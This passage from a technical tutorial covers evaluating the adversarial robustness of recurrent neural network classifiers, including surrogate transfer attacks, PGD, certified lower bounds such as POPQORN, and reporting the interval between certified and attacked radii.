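| Perturbation fools only the surrogate | Result on both networks ($I_5$), cosine between gradients | Other surrogates, or a direct attack | Very little |
| Attack ignores later steps | Comparison with an attack on the whole sequence | Use the loss on the final label | Some against that type of online attacker |

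### Several surrogates

Transfer is worth trying even after repairs, because a surrogate may have usable gradients where the target doesn't. Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. They also suggest crafting one perturbation against several surrogates at once. For a recurrent target, a reasonable set would include another recurrent network and a feedforward network such as WaveCNN, since the two types may have different faults.

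The evaluator can try to improve a failed transfer by testing parts of it. In the linear example, the transferred perturbation fails at a budget of 0.2, but removing the changes to the first 40 steps makes it succeed. The changes to the last ten steps alone lower the final state by 1.30. These tests take only a few runs of the target.

A failed transfer can also give a direct attack a better starting point. In the saturated readout with a thousand inputs, a perturbation of 0.0012 per input lowers $z$ from 2 to 0.8. The label stays the same, but the gradient no longer rounds to zero, so PGD can then lower $z$ enough to change the label.

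### The lower bound

The last step is to calculate $\beta$ with a method such as POPQORN or Cert-RNN. For the linear network, POPQORN's bound would be exact, because the network has no nonlinear activations to bound.

Recent work tries to reduce the slack in other networks. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) chooses the planes that bound an LSTM's nonlinear functions by combining measures of volume and area, and can use several planes instead of one pair. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that an error in the enclosure at an early step passes through the recurrent weights before reaching the output, so tightening the early steps may help most.

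Hamelbeck and Schiffer instead calculate a certified upper limit on how steeply an RNN's output can change. As in CLEVER-RNN, dividing the margin between two labels by a limit on the margin's steepness gives a lower bound on the radius, but here the bound is guaranteed. For the linear network, the limit in $L_2$ is 2.29 and the margin is 1, which gives 0.44, the true $L_2$ radius. On a simulated system of water tanks, their limits stayed reasonably tight as the sequences became longer. That experiment didn't test a classifier, so it is unclear how useful the lower bounds would be for one.

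### Reporting the interval

Suppose an evaluator of the linear network has run only the three faulty attacks. The certificate gives $\beta = 0.1005$ and the best attack gives $u = 0.244$, so the failures at a budget of 0.2 don't show whether an adversarial example exists within that budget. Random noise then flips the label at 0.2, which lowers $u$ to 0.2 and shows that all three attacks missed an existing adversarial example. The full gradient attack then lowers $u$ to 0.1005, which matches $\beta$.

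For a real recurrent network, the interval will usually stay wide, as it did for Ko and colleagues' digit classifiers. There would be no particular reason to choose a single number from the middle of it.

The evaluator should therefore report $\beta$ and $u$, along with the threat model and the attack that produced $u$. They should also list every failed attack at a budget between $\beta$ and $u$, with the diagnosis or a note that the failure remains unexplained. If an attack failed there despite passing every test, planted perturbations can help estimate its power, and Bayes' rule then gives a probability that the network is robust at that budget. This probability doesn't change $\beta$, which only a better certificate can raise.
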